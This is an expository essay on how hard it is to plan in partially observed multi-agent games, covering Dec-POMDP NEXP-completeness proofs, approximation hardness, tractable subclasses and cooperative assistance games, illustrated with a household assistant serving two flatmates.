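# How Hard It Is to Solve Partially Observed Games: Shared Payoffs, Diverging Payoffs and Assistants for Several People

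## The models and the measures of difficulty

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is a mathematical model of several agents who act over time while each sees only part of the situation. Examples include robot football teams, the separate controllers of a power grid, and two people who share a flat with a software assistant. What it means to solve a POSG depends on the payoffs. If all the agents receive the same payoff, solving the game means finding the joint plan that maximizes that payoff. If their payoffs differ, there is usually no plan that is best for everyone, so solving the game means finding an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no agent can gain by changing only its own plan.

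Both tasks can be extremely hard for two separate reasons. Information may be spread over the agents, so that none of them knows everything the group knows, and the agents' payoffs may conflict. Either can occur without the other. In chess, the players' payoffs conflict, but both players see the whole board. Members of a rescue team with broken radios share a goal, but each may know things the others don't. Because difficulty from one source is easily blamed on the other, we need terms that distinguish them.

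### From one agent to several

Suppose an assistant runs a household by itself and can see everything that matters, such as what is in the fridge, whether the dishwasher is on and who is at home. At each step it picks an action, the household moves to a new state with some probability, and the assistant receives a reward, such as one for a clean kitchen. This is a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the household got there.

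If the assistant cannot see into the bedroom and has only a noisy motion sensor to tell it whether Ana, who lives there, is asleep, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Several sensor readings together can be much more informative than one, so a good plan has to depend on the whole sequence of readings so far. An MDP is the special case in which every observation reveals the state.

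In the next model, Ana acts too. She knows what is in her shopping bag, the assistant knows what is in the fridge, and both want a decent dinner. A model with two or more agents, separate observations and one shared payoff is a Dec-POMDP (the "Dec" is for "decentralized"). Ana and the assistant may agree on a joint plan beforehand, but once the day starts, each acts only on their own observations. If they can send messages, the model must include them as actions for the sender and observations for the receiver.

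Finally Ben moves in. Ana likes the flat at 18 degrees and Ben likes it at 22, so one shared payoff no longer describes the household, and each agent gets a payoff of its own. That is a POSG. (The assistant is an agent as well and needs a payoff too. What it should be, when Ana and Ben disagree, is a choice for whoever designs the assistant.)

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define the team version as a list of components. Giving every agent its own reward function turns their list into a POSG, the tuple ⟨N, S, s₀, {Aᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}, {Ωᵢ}, O, T⟩:

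| Symbol | Meaning | In the household |
|---|---|---|
| N | the set of agents | Ana, Ben, the assistant |
| S, s₀ | the possible states, and the one at the start | everything relevant about the flat and the people in it |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i | turn up the heating, cook, send a message |
| P(s, a, s′) | the probability of moving from state s to s′ when the agents' joint action is a | the oven probably heats up, but may trip the fuse |
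| Rᵢ(s, a, s′) | agent i's reward for that step | Ben's comfort at the new temperature |
| Ωᵢ | the observations agent i can receive | a sensor reading, a glance into the fridge |
| O(s, a, s′, o) | the probability that the agents receive the joint observation o after that step | how often the motion sensor misses someone |
| T | the horizon, the number of steps | one evening in ten-minute steps |

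The earlier models are special cases of this one. If all the Rᵢ are equal, the model is a Dec-POMDP. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, classes this correspondence as an identity by definition, which needs no proof because the two models are the same tuple under two names. If N is reduced to one agent, the model is a POMDP.

A policy δᵢ for agent i is a rule that assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent might have received. Given a policy for everyone, written δ, agent i's value is the expected sum of its rewards over the horizon:

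Vᵢ(δ) = E[ Σₜ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], with t running from 0 to T − 1.

A policy specifies an action for every sequence of readings an agent might receive, so even small problems have large policies. Suppose a single assistant has three actions to choose from and a sensor that reports only "movement" or "no movement" at each step. Over ten steps, it might have to respond to 1,023 reading sequences (counting the empty one at the start), so there are 3¹⁰²³ different policies, roughly a 1 followed by 488 zeros.

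### Nash equilibrium, and why a shared payoff does not make it optimal

A Nash equilibrium is a policy profile δ in which no agent can raise its own value by changing only its own policy. That is, Vᵢ(δ) ≥ Vᵢ(δ′ᵢ, δ₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy δ′ᵢ, where δ₋ᵢ is the other agents' policies.

The definition doesn't require the outcome to be good. Suppose Ana and the assistant must each decide, without talking, whether to set up dinner in the kitchen or the garden. Ana brings the food and the assistant lays the table, so a mismatch is worthless to both. Each number below is the payoff that both of them receive.

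| | Assistant: kitchen | Assistant: garden |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: kitchen** | 10 | 0 |
| **Ana: garden** | 0 | 1 |

Both choosing the kitchen is an equilibrium and also the best joint plan. Both choosing the garden is an equilibrium too, because if either Ana or the assistant switches to the kitchen alone, the payoff falls from 1 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each picks the kitchen with probability 1/11. Either choice then pays 10/11 on average, so neither has a reason to change, although both do worse than if they had both chosen the garden.

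So two agents with identical payoffs can be stuck in an equilibrium that gives them a tenth of what they could have. When payoffs are shared, the best joint plan is always an equilibrium, because any deviation that helped one agent would help all of them and so produce a better plan. But an equilibrium need not be the best joint plan. Finding the best joint plan and finding an equilibrium are therefore different tasks even when payoffs are shared, and a hardness result for one does not automatically apply to the other.

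Another problem arises if the garden is also worth 10, because there are then two best plans. A central planner who dictates both moves can pick either one. Ana and the assistant, choosing separately, can each pick half of a different best plan and end up with 0. Garrido-Merchán warns that treating a common-payoff game as one decision over joint actions preserves the optimal value but loses the information about which optimal action each agent will select.

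### Measuring difficulty

Complexity theory mostly deals in decision problems, questions with a yes-or-no answer. To turn planning into one, fix a threshold K and ask whether some policy has a value of at least K. Finding the best policy can be no easier than answering that, as Bernstein and colleagues point out. (Equilibria need a different treatment. If agents may randomise, a finite game always has a Nash equilibrium, so "is there one?" is a silly question, and theorists measure the difficulty of finding one with a class of search problems called PPAD.)

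A complexity class is the set of problems that can be solved within a given limit on time or memory, where the limit depends on the input size n. P contains the problems that can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, whether or not one can be found that quickly. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proposed list is easy to check against the friendship records, but no known method finds one significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

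PSPACE is the class of problems that need only polynomial memory, however long they take. EXP allows exponential time, 2 raised to some power of n. NEXP stands to EXP as NP stands to P: the solution may be exponentially long, and checking it may take exponential time, but the guess comes for free. Each class contains the one before it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP

NP lies inside PSPACE because a machine can try all candidate solutions one after another, reusing the same memory each time. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many configurations, and it would loop forever if it repeated one.

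Theorists use reductions to place a problem in this chain. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that converts any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so anyone who can solve B can also solve A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it. It is complete if it also belongs to the class, which makes it one of the hardest problems in that class.

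The difficulty that a completeness result establishes depends on which complexity classes differ. The time hierarchy theorems show that a large enough increase in the time allowed always makes more problems solvable, which implies that P is not EXP and NP is not NEXP. A NEXP-complete problem therefore provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. A PSPACE-complete problem might have one, because P might still equal PSPACE. It is also unknown whether PSPACE equals NEXP and whether EXP equals NEXP, though most theorists expect that neither does. If EXP and NEXP differ, NEXP-complete problems need more than exponential time in the worst case.

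Complexity questions described as open may have been settled recently, because AI systems have resolved a great many of them since September 2026. In early October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, including the unique games conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate optimisation problems. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of those results brings P versus NP any closer to being solved. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The result raised the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%, he wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). But it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), and on December 3 Computational Complexity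 still listed P versus NP as open.

If P equalled NP, then EXP would equal NEXP. This follows from a padding argument, which adds exponentially many blanks to the input so that exponential time becomes polynomial in the new length. So a proof that EXP and NEXP differ would also prove P ≠ NP, and no one has found one. Nor is anyone close to proving that EXP and NEXP are equal. In October an OpenAI model refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any algorithm for a standard NP-complete problem must be. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the result also yields a faster way to simulate a machine that guesses. But for a guessing machine that runs for 2ⁿ steps, it cuts the exponent in the simulation's running time only from about 2ⁿ to about 2ⁿ(log n)³/√n. EXP = NEXP would need an exponent polynomial in n.

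The evidence that PSPACE versus NEXP is still open is more indirect. A proof that the two classes differ would imply that some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size circuits, and on October 7 Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, named that statement among the great problems missing from OpenAI's list. Together with Fortnow's remark in late November about the lack of techniques, this makes it fairly safe to treat the question as open too.

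### What the results assume

Complexity results about planning depend on details that seem minor. In *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) varied the type of policy and the way the model is written down, and found complexity classes ranging from logarithmic memory to exponential memory. Three conventions apply from here on unless stated otherwise.

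The input is the full set of tables, with an entry for every state, joint action and next state. Running time is measured against the size of the input, so such large tables allow an algorithm more time. A flat with 20 on-off features has 2²⁰ states, a little over a million, and an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states may be exponential in the number of features. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000) proved in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* that computing an optimal policy can take more than polynomial time when the description of the system is very compact.

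Second, the horizon is finite and at most polynomial in the size of the input. Without that limit, a ten-digit number in the input could specify billions of steps. Bernstein and colleagues also keep the horizon below the number of states. This restriction strengthens their hardness results, since even short problems are hard, but their upper bounds depend on it.

Thirdly, the task is planning rather than learning. A planner knows the tables and has to decide how to act, while a learner has to find out how the household works by acting in it. Hardness mostly carries over from planning to learning, because anyone who has the tables could simulate the household and let the learner practise on the simulation. Efficient planning methods carry over less well, because they may need the tables that a learner lacks. Garrido-Merchán calls this mismatch "the most common source of confusion in the area".

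All of these are also worst-case results. They describe the hardest instances of a given size, and the problem for a particular flat may be far easier.

### Two reference points for a single agent

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, settled the single-agent cases. MDPs are complete for P. The algorithm works backwards from the last step: if Vₜ₊₁(s′) is the most the assistant can still earn from state s′ at time t + 1, then

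Vₜ(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [ R(s, a, s′) + Vₜ₊₁(s′) ].

Filling in the whole table takes about T × |S|² × |A| operations. For 50 steps, 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is half a billion, which a laptop can handle easily. Because the problem is P-complete, highly parallel computers most likely cannot speed this up dramatically.

Solving finite-horizon POMDPs is PSPACE-complete. The hardness can be shown from the standard PSPACE-complete problem, which is to decide whether a logical formula is true when its variables alternate between "there is a value" and "for every value". In the corresponding POMDP, the agent sets the "there is" variables and chance sets the "for every" variables, in order, and the agent sees each value as it is set. Before the first variable is set, the process secretly picks one clause of the formula, and at the end it gives a reward of 1 if that clause is true. The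 agent doesn't know which clause was picked, so it can't aim to satisfy only that one. It is certain of the reward only if it can satisfy every clause whatever values chance chooses, which is possible exactly when the formula is true.

The same problem can be solved in polynomial memory, even though the best policy may be far too long to write down. The assistant can search a tree of possible futures. For each action, it considers each reading that might follow, works out the best continuation for that reading, adds up the results, and erases the working before trying the next action. At any moment it stores one branch, at most T levels deep. This works because the best action after hearing footsteps doesn't depend on what the assistant would do after hearing silence, so it can settle the two cases separately. If Ana also acts and cannot tell which of the two the assistant heard, she has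 to make one choice that suits both cases, and finding the best joint plan becomes NEXP-complete.

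## Why planning for a team with private observations is so hard

Two agents with private observations can't work out the best action for each case separately, as a single assistant can. Ana's best action after the doorbell rings depends on what the assistant will do in each case she can't rule out. The assistant's best action in each of those cases depends on what Ana will do in every case the assistant can't rule out, and these dependencies may continue until every choice in one policy depends on every choice in the other. Comparing whole joint policies avoids this circularity, but there are a great many to compare.

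### Guess the plan, then check it

Suppose each agent has two actions and two possible observations per step. By the same count as for the single assistant, each agent must choose an action for each of 2ʰ − 1 observation sequences over a horizon of h steps, so it has 2^(2ʰ − 1) deterministic policies.

| Horizon h | Observation sequences | Policies per agent | Joint policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
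| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

(Randomising doesn't help a team. The value of a randomised joint plan is an average over deterministic ones, and at least one of those is as good as the average.)

Checking a given plan takes much less computation than finding one, and Bernstein and colleagues use this to prove their upper bound. A nondeterministic machine guesses a joint policy and writes it down, which takes exponential time because the policy has exponentially many entries. Once the policy is fixed, neither agent has any decisions left to make, so the machine can evaluate it by going through every combination of observation sequences, computing the probability of each state after each one, and adding up the expected rewards. This also takes exponential time because there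 are exponentially many combinations. A joint policy worth at least K exists exactly when some guess passes this check, so the problem is in NEXP.

A real computer can't guess a joint policy, and trying every one in turn takes doubly exponential time, meaning 2 raised to a power that is itself exponential in the size of the input. We need a lower bound to show that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth.

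### A tiling puzzle in disguise

The lower bound starts from a puzzle about square tiles. It consists of some tile types, a list H of the pairs that may stand side by side, a list V of the pairs that may stand one above the other, and a number k. The task is to decide whether a grid of 2ᵏ by 2ᵏ squares can be covered so that all neighbouring tiles are allowed pairs. For k = 10 the grid has just over a million squares, although the puzzle's description may fit on an index card.

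This puzzle is NEXP-complete. Roughly, a row of tiles can record a computer's entire memory at one moment, and the next row can record it one step later. The lists H and V force each row to follow from the previous one according to the computer's program. A grid with 2ᵏ rows has room for an exponentially long computation, and wherever the lists allow more than one tile, the choice represents a guess in that computation.

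Bernstein and colleagues first turned the puzzle into a Dec-POMDP in 2000. Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2007), in *Competition adds complexity*, simplified the construction. In their version, with Ana and the assistant as the two agents, the game goes as follows:

1. Chance picks one check from a long list, with every check equally likely. The list has one check for each square (do both agents put the same tile there?) and one for each pair of neighbouring squares (do the two tiles fit?). For k = 10, that makes 3,143,680 checks.
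2. Each agent sees a position in the grid, one bit at a time, 2k bits in all. If the check concerns a single square, both see the same position. If it concerns two neighbours, Ana sees one position and the assistant sees the other. (For squares side by side, Ana gets the left one.) Neither agent learns which check chance picked.
3. Each agent names a tile. This is the only action that has any effect.
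4. If the tiles pass the check, both agents receive 1. If not, both receive −2²ᵏ⁺², which is about −4.2 million for k = 10.

A policy in this game assigns a tile to every sequence of 2k bits, so it fills the whole grid. If the puzzle has a solution, Ana and the assistant can memorise it beforehand and pass every check, so the game's value is 1.

Now suppose the team can get a positive expected reward. Then they must pass every check, because the penalty is larger than the number of checks, so a single failure would make the average negative. Because they pass all the single-square checks, both have the same filling in mind, and because they also pass all the neighbour checks, this filling obeys both lists and solves the puzzle. The team can therefore get a positive expected reward exactly when a tiling exists.

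For this to count as a reduction, the game must be about as small as the description of the puzzle. A separate state for every position would make it too large, so the process never stores a full position. To check a single square, it generates the square's position one random bit at a time, showing each bit to both agents and discarding it before generating the next.

Squares in neighbouring columns have column numbers n and n + 1. In binary, these numbers agree up to some bit, where n has a 0 and n + 1 has a 1. After that, n has only 1s and n + 1 has only 0s. Columns 7 and 8, for instance, are 0111 and 1000, while 5 and 6 are 0101 and 0110. The process chooses at random, in advance, the bit where the difference begins, and from then on it only has to count bits. For k = 10, the game has fewer than a thousand states and lasts about 25 steps.

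Planning for a two-agent team is therefore NEXP-hard. Adding agents doesn't make the problem easier, since the extra agents may have nothing to do. So finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents that is two or more, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm.

It also follows that, unless PSPACE equals NEXP, no fast procedure can turn every Dec-POMDP into an equivalent POMDP. Slower conversions exist. Garrido-Merchán describes an exact one that turns the team's problem into an MDP for a single planner. But each state of that MDP is a probability distribution over the hidden state and everything the agents may have seen and done, so the planner still has to deal with an exponential number of histories.

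### If one agent sees both positions

The argument depends on neither agent knowing what the other saw. One example is a puzzle with only red and blue tiles. The only pair allowed side by side is a red tile with a blue tile to its right. Tiles of the same colour may stand one above the other. No row can be longer than two tiles, so a grid with 1,024 columns has no solution.

Suppose the assistant now sees both positions, while Ana still sees only her own. Ana always says "red". The assistant says "blue" if its square is directly to the right of Ana's and "red" otherwise. They pass every check and get the full value of 1, even though the puzzle has no solution. A positive value no longer implies that a tiling exists, so the proof fails.

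The trick doesn't work when positions are private. If the assistant sees column 300, Ana may be looking at the same square, where the right answer is red, or at the square to its left, where the right answer is blue. The assistant has to give the same answer in both cases.

This shows that the difficulty in this proof depends on having two agents, neither of whom knows what the other has observed. Planning for a team with one fully informed member could still be hard, since a different reduction might work.

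### When the team jointly knows everything

In the tiling game, Ana and the assistant lack each other's observations, and neither of them sees some other facts, such as where the neighbouring columns begin to differ. The facts hidden from both might make the problem hard.

To test this, we can look at decentralized MDPs (Dec-MDPs), which are Dec-POMDPs where the agents' observations together always determine the state. In 2000, Bernstein and colleagues proved that Dec-MDPs are NEXP-complete for three or more agents. They took a hard two-agent problem and added a third agent that sees the entire state but has only one action, so it can neither use its knowledge nor pass it on. Its observations satisfy the definition without helping the other two agents. For two agents, they could show only that the problem was PSPACE-hard and in NEXP, and they thought it might be easier.

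The 2002 version by Bernstein and colleagues proved that two-agent Dec-MDPs are NEXP-complete as well. The difficulty was that the process must determine whether the two positions are equal or adjacent, but can't store them without using too many states. Each part of what it stores must also be visible to at least one agent. So the process first collects the tiles, and only then has each agent repeat its position bit by bit while the process computes how the two positions are related.

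The process detects lies by storing one randomly chosen bit of each position and penalising an agent who repeats that bit wrongly. Ana and the assistant can each see which of the other's bits will be checked, but not which of their own. Any lie might therefore be caught, so a plan with a perfect score cannot include one.

Here the team shares a single payoff, and its members together know everything there is to know about the state. Planning is still NEXP-complete, so spreading information over the agents is enough to cause the difficulty without any conflict. (Conflict can add to it: Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that a version with competing teams is complete for the larger class NEXP^NP.)

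### Near-optimal plans

Most households would be happy with a plan that is 99% as good as the best one, and the tiling game doesn't rule out finding such plans quickly. For k = 10, rewards range from about −4.2 million to 1. A perfect tiling has a value of 1, and a filling that fails a single check has a value of about −0.33. The difference of 1.33 is roughly three ten-millionths of the reward range. A planner whose error may be as large as one millionth of that range therefore cannot distinguish a solvable puzzle from one whose best filling has a single flaw.

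The original construction from 2000 has the same weakness, although its rewards are only 0 and −1. Chance picks the two positions independently, so for k = 10 any particular pair comes up about once in a trillion games, and a single pair of tiles that doesn't fit barely lowers the average reward.

(It also matters how we measure the error. If someone multiplies all the rewards by a billion, an allowed error of 0.1 becomes a very strict demand, although the problem is the same. A hardness result for a fixed error ε therefore says something about near-optimal planning only if the rewards have a fixed scale.)

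To show that approximation is hard, we need a game in which every wrong solution fails a large share of the checks. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein, in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003), used the theory of interactive proofs to represent teams of agents as multi-prover interactive protocols. They proved complexity bounds that hold even for approximate solutions. For Dec-POMDPs, finding a plan within ε of the best is also NEXP-hard.

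In a multi-prover protocol, two or more provers with unlimited computing power try to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier can toss coins but has only polynomial time. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate with each other once the questions start. If the statement is true, honest provers must convince the verifier with probability above 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of the input. If it is false, no provers may succeed with probability above 2⁻ⁿ. MIP is the class of problems that have such protocols. Babai, Fortnow and Lund (1991) proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that MIP = NEXP.

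A protocol like this is very close to a Dec-POMDP. The provers are the agents, the questions are their observations, and their answers are their actions. The verifier is the environment, which gives a reward of 1 if it accepts their answers and 0 otherwise. The best joint policy has an expected reward of almost 1 if the statement is true and almost 0 if it is false. We could therefore determine whether the statement is true even with a planner that might be off by 0.4.

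The simple translation works directly only for models described more compactly than by full tables. A verifier with polynomial memory can be in exponentially many configurations, and a model written out as full tables has no room for a separate state for each. For full tables, the environment's state must omit most of what the agents have observed, as in the tiling game, and the translation must still preserve the gap. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, report the approximation result for Dec-MDPs without limiting it to compact descriptions.

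The large gap between true and false statements comes from two ideas, one of which the tiling game also uses. The verifier asks one prover all its questions, then asks the other prover one of them, chosen at random. Because the second prover doesn't know the other questions, the two can't safely adapt their answers as the questioning proceeds, and might as well have written them all down in advance. A single prover without this cross-check can adapt, and single-prover protocols reach only PSPACE. Adding a second prover therefore has the same effect on complexity as adding a second agent.

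The other idea is to encode the solution so that a small error changes almost all of the encoding. The provers answer questions about this encoding, which is a polynomial with values at many more points than the solution has. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so changing a line at one point changes it almost everywhere. Similarly, if a polynomial has many variables and each can take m values, two different polynomials of total degree d agree on at most a share d/m of the points. With d = 20 and m = 2,000, that is 1%. Two solutions that differ in a single place therefore have encodings that differ in at least 99% of places, so the verifier can find flaws with far fewer questions than if it checked the solution directly.

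*Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) describes approximate planners that handle hundreds of agents and long horizons, but none of the effective ones guarantees the quality of its plans. According to the paper, no method can bound its absolute error without taking doubly exponential time, assuming that EXP and NEXP differ. That is slightly too strong, since the assumption rules out only exponential-time methods, but the known brute-force search does take doubly exponential time.

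It is even hard to tell how well the approximate planners do. We can compare them with one another, but all of them may have missed a much better plan. To rule this out, we need an upper bound on how well any plan can do, and the bounds that are easy to compute tend to be too loose to help.

### Teams that are easier to plan for

All of this concerns the worst case. In the tiling game, that case depends on the bits Ana sees being correlated with the bits the assistant sees, in a way that neither can fully work out. In many real teams, the agents' observations are less closely linked.

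Goldman and Zilberstein use the example of two robots that have to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each robot knows its own location but can't see the other, and its attempts to move sometimes fail. Their transitions are independent, because where each robot ends up depends only on where it was and what it did. Their observations are also independent, because what each robot sees depends only on its own location and action. Their two locations together make up the whole state.

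Under these conditions, a robot can ignore its earlier locations because they contain no information about the other robot that is still useful. Its policy therefore needs only one action for each location and time step. With 100 locations and 10 steps, that is 1,000 entries, whereas a policy that responded to every sequence of locations could need about 10¹⁸. A nondeterministic machine can therefore guess a joint policy and check it in polynomial time, which puts the problem in NP.

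This class of problems is also NP-hard, because choosing a joint plan for two agents with private information is NP-hard even in very simple one-off decisions. *Complexity of Decentralized Control* (Allen and Zilberstein, 2009) traces the NP-completeness result to this work and to that of Becker and colleagues, who had studied the same class.

If the robots have only one possible meeting point and every move costs the same, the problem drops to P, because each robot can take its quickest route. With several possible meeting points, the team can compute the quickest routes to each and choose the best point beforehand, provided that neither robot would ever gain by changing its destination on the way. Goldman and Zilberstein also show that the independence conditions are essential, since without them a team with a goal is as hard to plan for as any other.

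How far can we relax these conditions? Not very far, as it turns out. Allen and Zilberstein looked at three kinds of team that seem only loosely connected, and all three are NEXP-complete:

| What connects the agents | Worst-case complexity | Result from |
|---|---|---|
| Only the joint reward | NP-complete | Goldman and Zilberstein |
| Only a single shared goal, with equal action costs | P-complete | Goldman and Zilberstein |
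| Transitions and observations, while the reward splits into separate parts | NEXP-complete | Allen and Zilberstein |
| Certain events, after which another agent's actions have different effects | NEXP-complete | Allen and Zilberstein |
| Each agent's influence on which actions the other can take | NEXP-complete | Allen and Zilberstein |

The result on events is perhaps the most surprising. Suppose Ana can't start cooking until the assistant has ordered the groceries, but the two otherwise work separately. Each knows their own situation exactly, and the team's reward is the sum of a reward for Ana's work and one for the assistant's. Even so, planning is as hard as in the general case if the number of such dependencies grows in proportion to the number of states. If it grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, the worst case falls to NP. A household with three or four dependencies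 may therefore be manageable, while one with hundreds may not.

The difficulty seems to depend more on whether one agent's actions affect what happens to another, or what the other sees, than on whether their rewards are connected. Even if Ana's part of the reward depends only on her own cooking, she still has to guess whether the groceries are coming.

Messages are less of a remedy than one might hope. If the agents can share everything at every step for free, they can plan like a single agent. But Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding messages with a cost doesn't lower the worst-case complexity, which makes sense, because the worst case includes teams for whom talking is too expensive to be worthwhile. They left open whether independent transitions and observations help when some of the state stays hidden from the whole team. (Limits on the agents' memory can also make planning easier,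 at the price of ruling out some good plans.)

### Planning without a time limit

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that infinite-horizon POMDPs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell, for every such problem, whether some policy reaches a given value. This holds whether the value is total reward (discounted or not), average reward per step, or the probability of avoiding a bad state forever.

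As Bernstein and colleagues point out, Dec-POMDPs inherit this, since a POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent. Dec-MDPs inherit it too, because adding an agent who sees the whole state but can't affect anything turns a POMDP into a two-agent Dec-MDP.

Undecidability is less of a practical obstacle when rewards are discounted. Suppose that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and counts 5% less than the one before. Everything after the first 104 steps is then worth less than 0.1 in total. A planner who accepts an error of that size can stop there and solve a finite problem, which is possible but may take an enormous amount of computation. Undiscounted total reward and average reward allow no such cut-off, because what happens after any given step may matter more than everything before it. A single agent already faces this problem, so it can't be caused by private information spread over a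 team or by conflicting payoffs.

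## Why an assistant for one person escapes the worst case

The tiling proof breaks down when one agent sees everything the other sees. An assistant that serves only Ana may be close to this situation. Suppose it can see the whole flat and everything she does, and knows everything she knows except what she wants. Planning for the two of them is then much easier than planning for a general team, even though their information is still unequal.

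### One player knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modeled this situation as what later work mostly calls an assistance game. The players are a human and an assistant, with action sets A_H and A_R (R for "robot"). The model has a set S of states, transition probabilities P, a set Θ of types θ that describe what the human wants, and a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players receive. At the start, chance draws the first state and a type from a distribution that both players know, and only the human learns θ. Both players see the state and each other's actions at every step. The assistant doesn't see its rewards during the game, because it could use them to work out θ.

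The human has a reason to teach the assistant her preferences. In an example from the same paper, Ana values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the assistant watches, and then the assistant makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49 and Ana ignores the assistant, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But two staples would lead the assistant to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. In the best joint plan, she does this whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

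So Ana's best action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on what she would have done with a different θ. The same circularity makes planning for teams so hard.

### A coordinator who doesn't know the goal

To get around it, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a method that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis published in 2013. The method introduces an imaginary coordinator who doesn't know θ and sees only the common information, which here means the states so far and both players' past actions. At each step the coordinator picks an action for the assistant and a prescription for Ana, which is a table with one action for each type. Ana looks up her own type and takes the action listed for it.

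Suppose she wants soup with probability 1/2, curry with probability 1/4 and salad with probability 1/4. Under the prescription, she chops onions if she wants soup or curry and washes lettuce if she wants salad. If she starts chopping onions, the coordinator rules out salad, and its belief becomes 2/3 soup and 1/3 curry.

Ana and the assistant don't need a real coordinator, because they both have all the information it would use. They can agree on its strategy beforehand, and each can then work out what it would choose.

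The coordinator is a single decision maker facing a hidden state, so its problem is a POMDP. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), which gives |S| · |Θ| possibilities. The belief about θ is also a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else in the history helps. There is an optimal joint plan in which the assistant considers only the current state and this belief, and Ana considers those and θ. (With a finite horizon, both also need to know how many steps are left.)

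Any Dec-POMDP has a coordinator like this, but its prescriptions usually have to cover exponentially many private histories. In the assistance game, Ana's table has only |Θ| lines at every step.

### Letting each type choose for itself

The table is short, but there are many ways to fill it in. With ten types and five actions for Ana, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 prescriptions. If the assistant also has five actions, the coordinator has 48,828,125 choices at every step. In general, the number of choices is |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R|, which grows exponentially with the number of types.

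Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing the prescriptions. They start from a plan σ for the assistant, which consists of an action a_R for now and, for each action a_H that Ana might take, a plan σ(a_H) to follow afterwards. Given σ, we can calculate what each type of Ana should do. If α_σ(s, θ) is the most that type θ can get from state s when the assistant follows σ, then

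α_σ(s, θ) = max over a_H of [ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + Σₛ′ P(s, a_H, a_R, s′) · α_σ(a_H)(s′, θ) ].

This loses nothing, because the team's expected reward is a weighted sum with one term for each type. Once the assistant's plan is fixed, what Ana would do if she wanted soup affects only the soup term. We can therefore choose Ana's action for each type separately. With ten types and five actions, this means checking 50 options instead of 9.8 million prescriptions.

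Malik and colleagues tested the method on a kitchen game. A person and a robot each add one ingredient, or nothing, at every step, and they get a reward only if they make the dish the person wanted. With two ingredients, the times to find an optimal plan were:

| Possible recipes | Standard exact method | Choosing type by type |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
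| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The number of possible plans for the assistant still grows quickly. If the person and the assistant have five actions each, there are 5 plans for one step, 15,625 for two steps and about 4.7 × 10²¹ for three, before the algorithm discards the bad ones.

A good plan also has to work with real people. In one optimal solution to the kitchen game, a person who wants soup adds tomatoes, while one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. She waits because any useful sandwich ingredient could also go into soup, so adding one wouldn't show the robot which dish she wants. Waiting works as a signal only if the robot expects it. In simulations, the pair made the right dish over 90% of the time when the person taught like this, about 70% when she played well but as if she were alone, and about 40% when she also made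 mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their reduction assumes we can program both players, which is "clearly infeasible in reality".

### Is the problem really easier?

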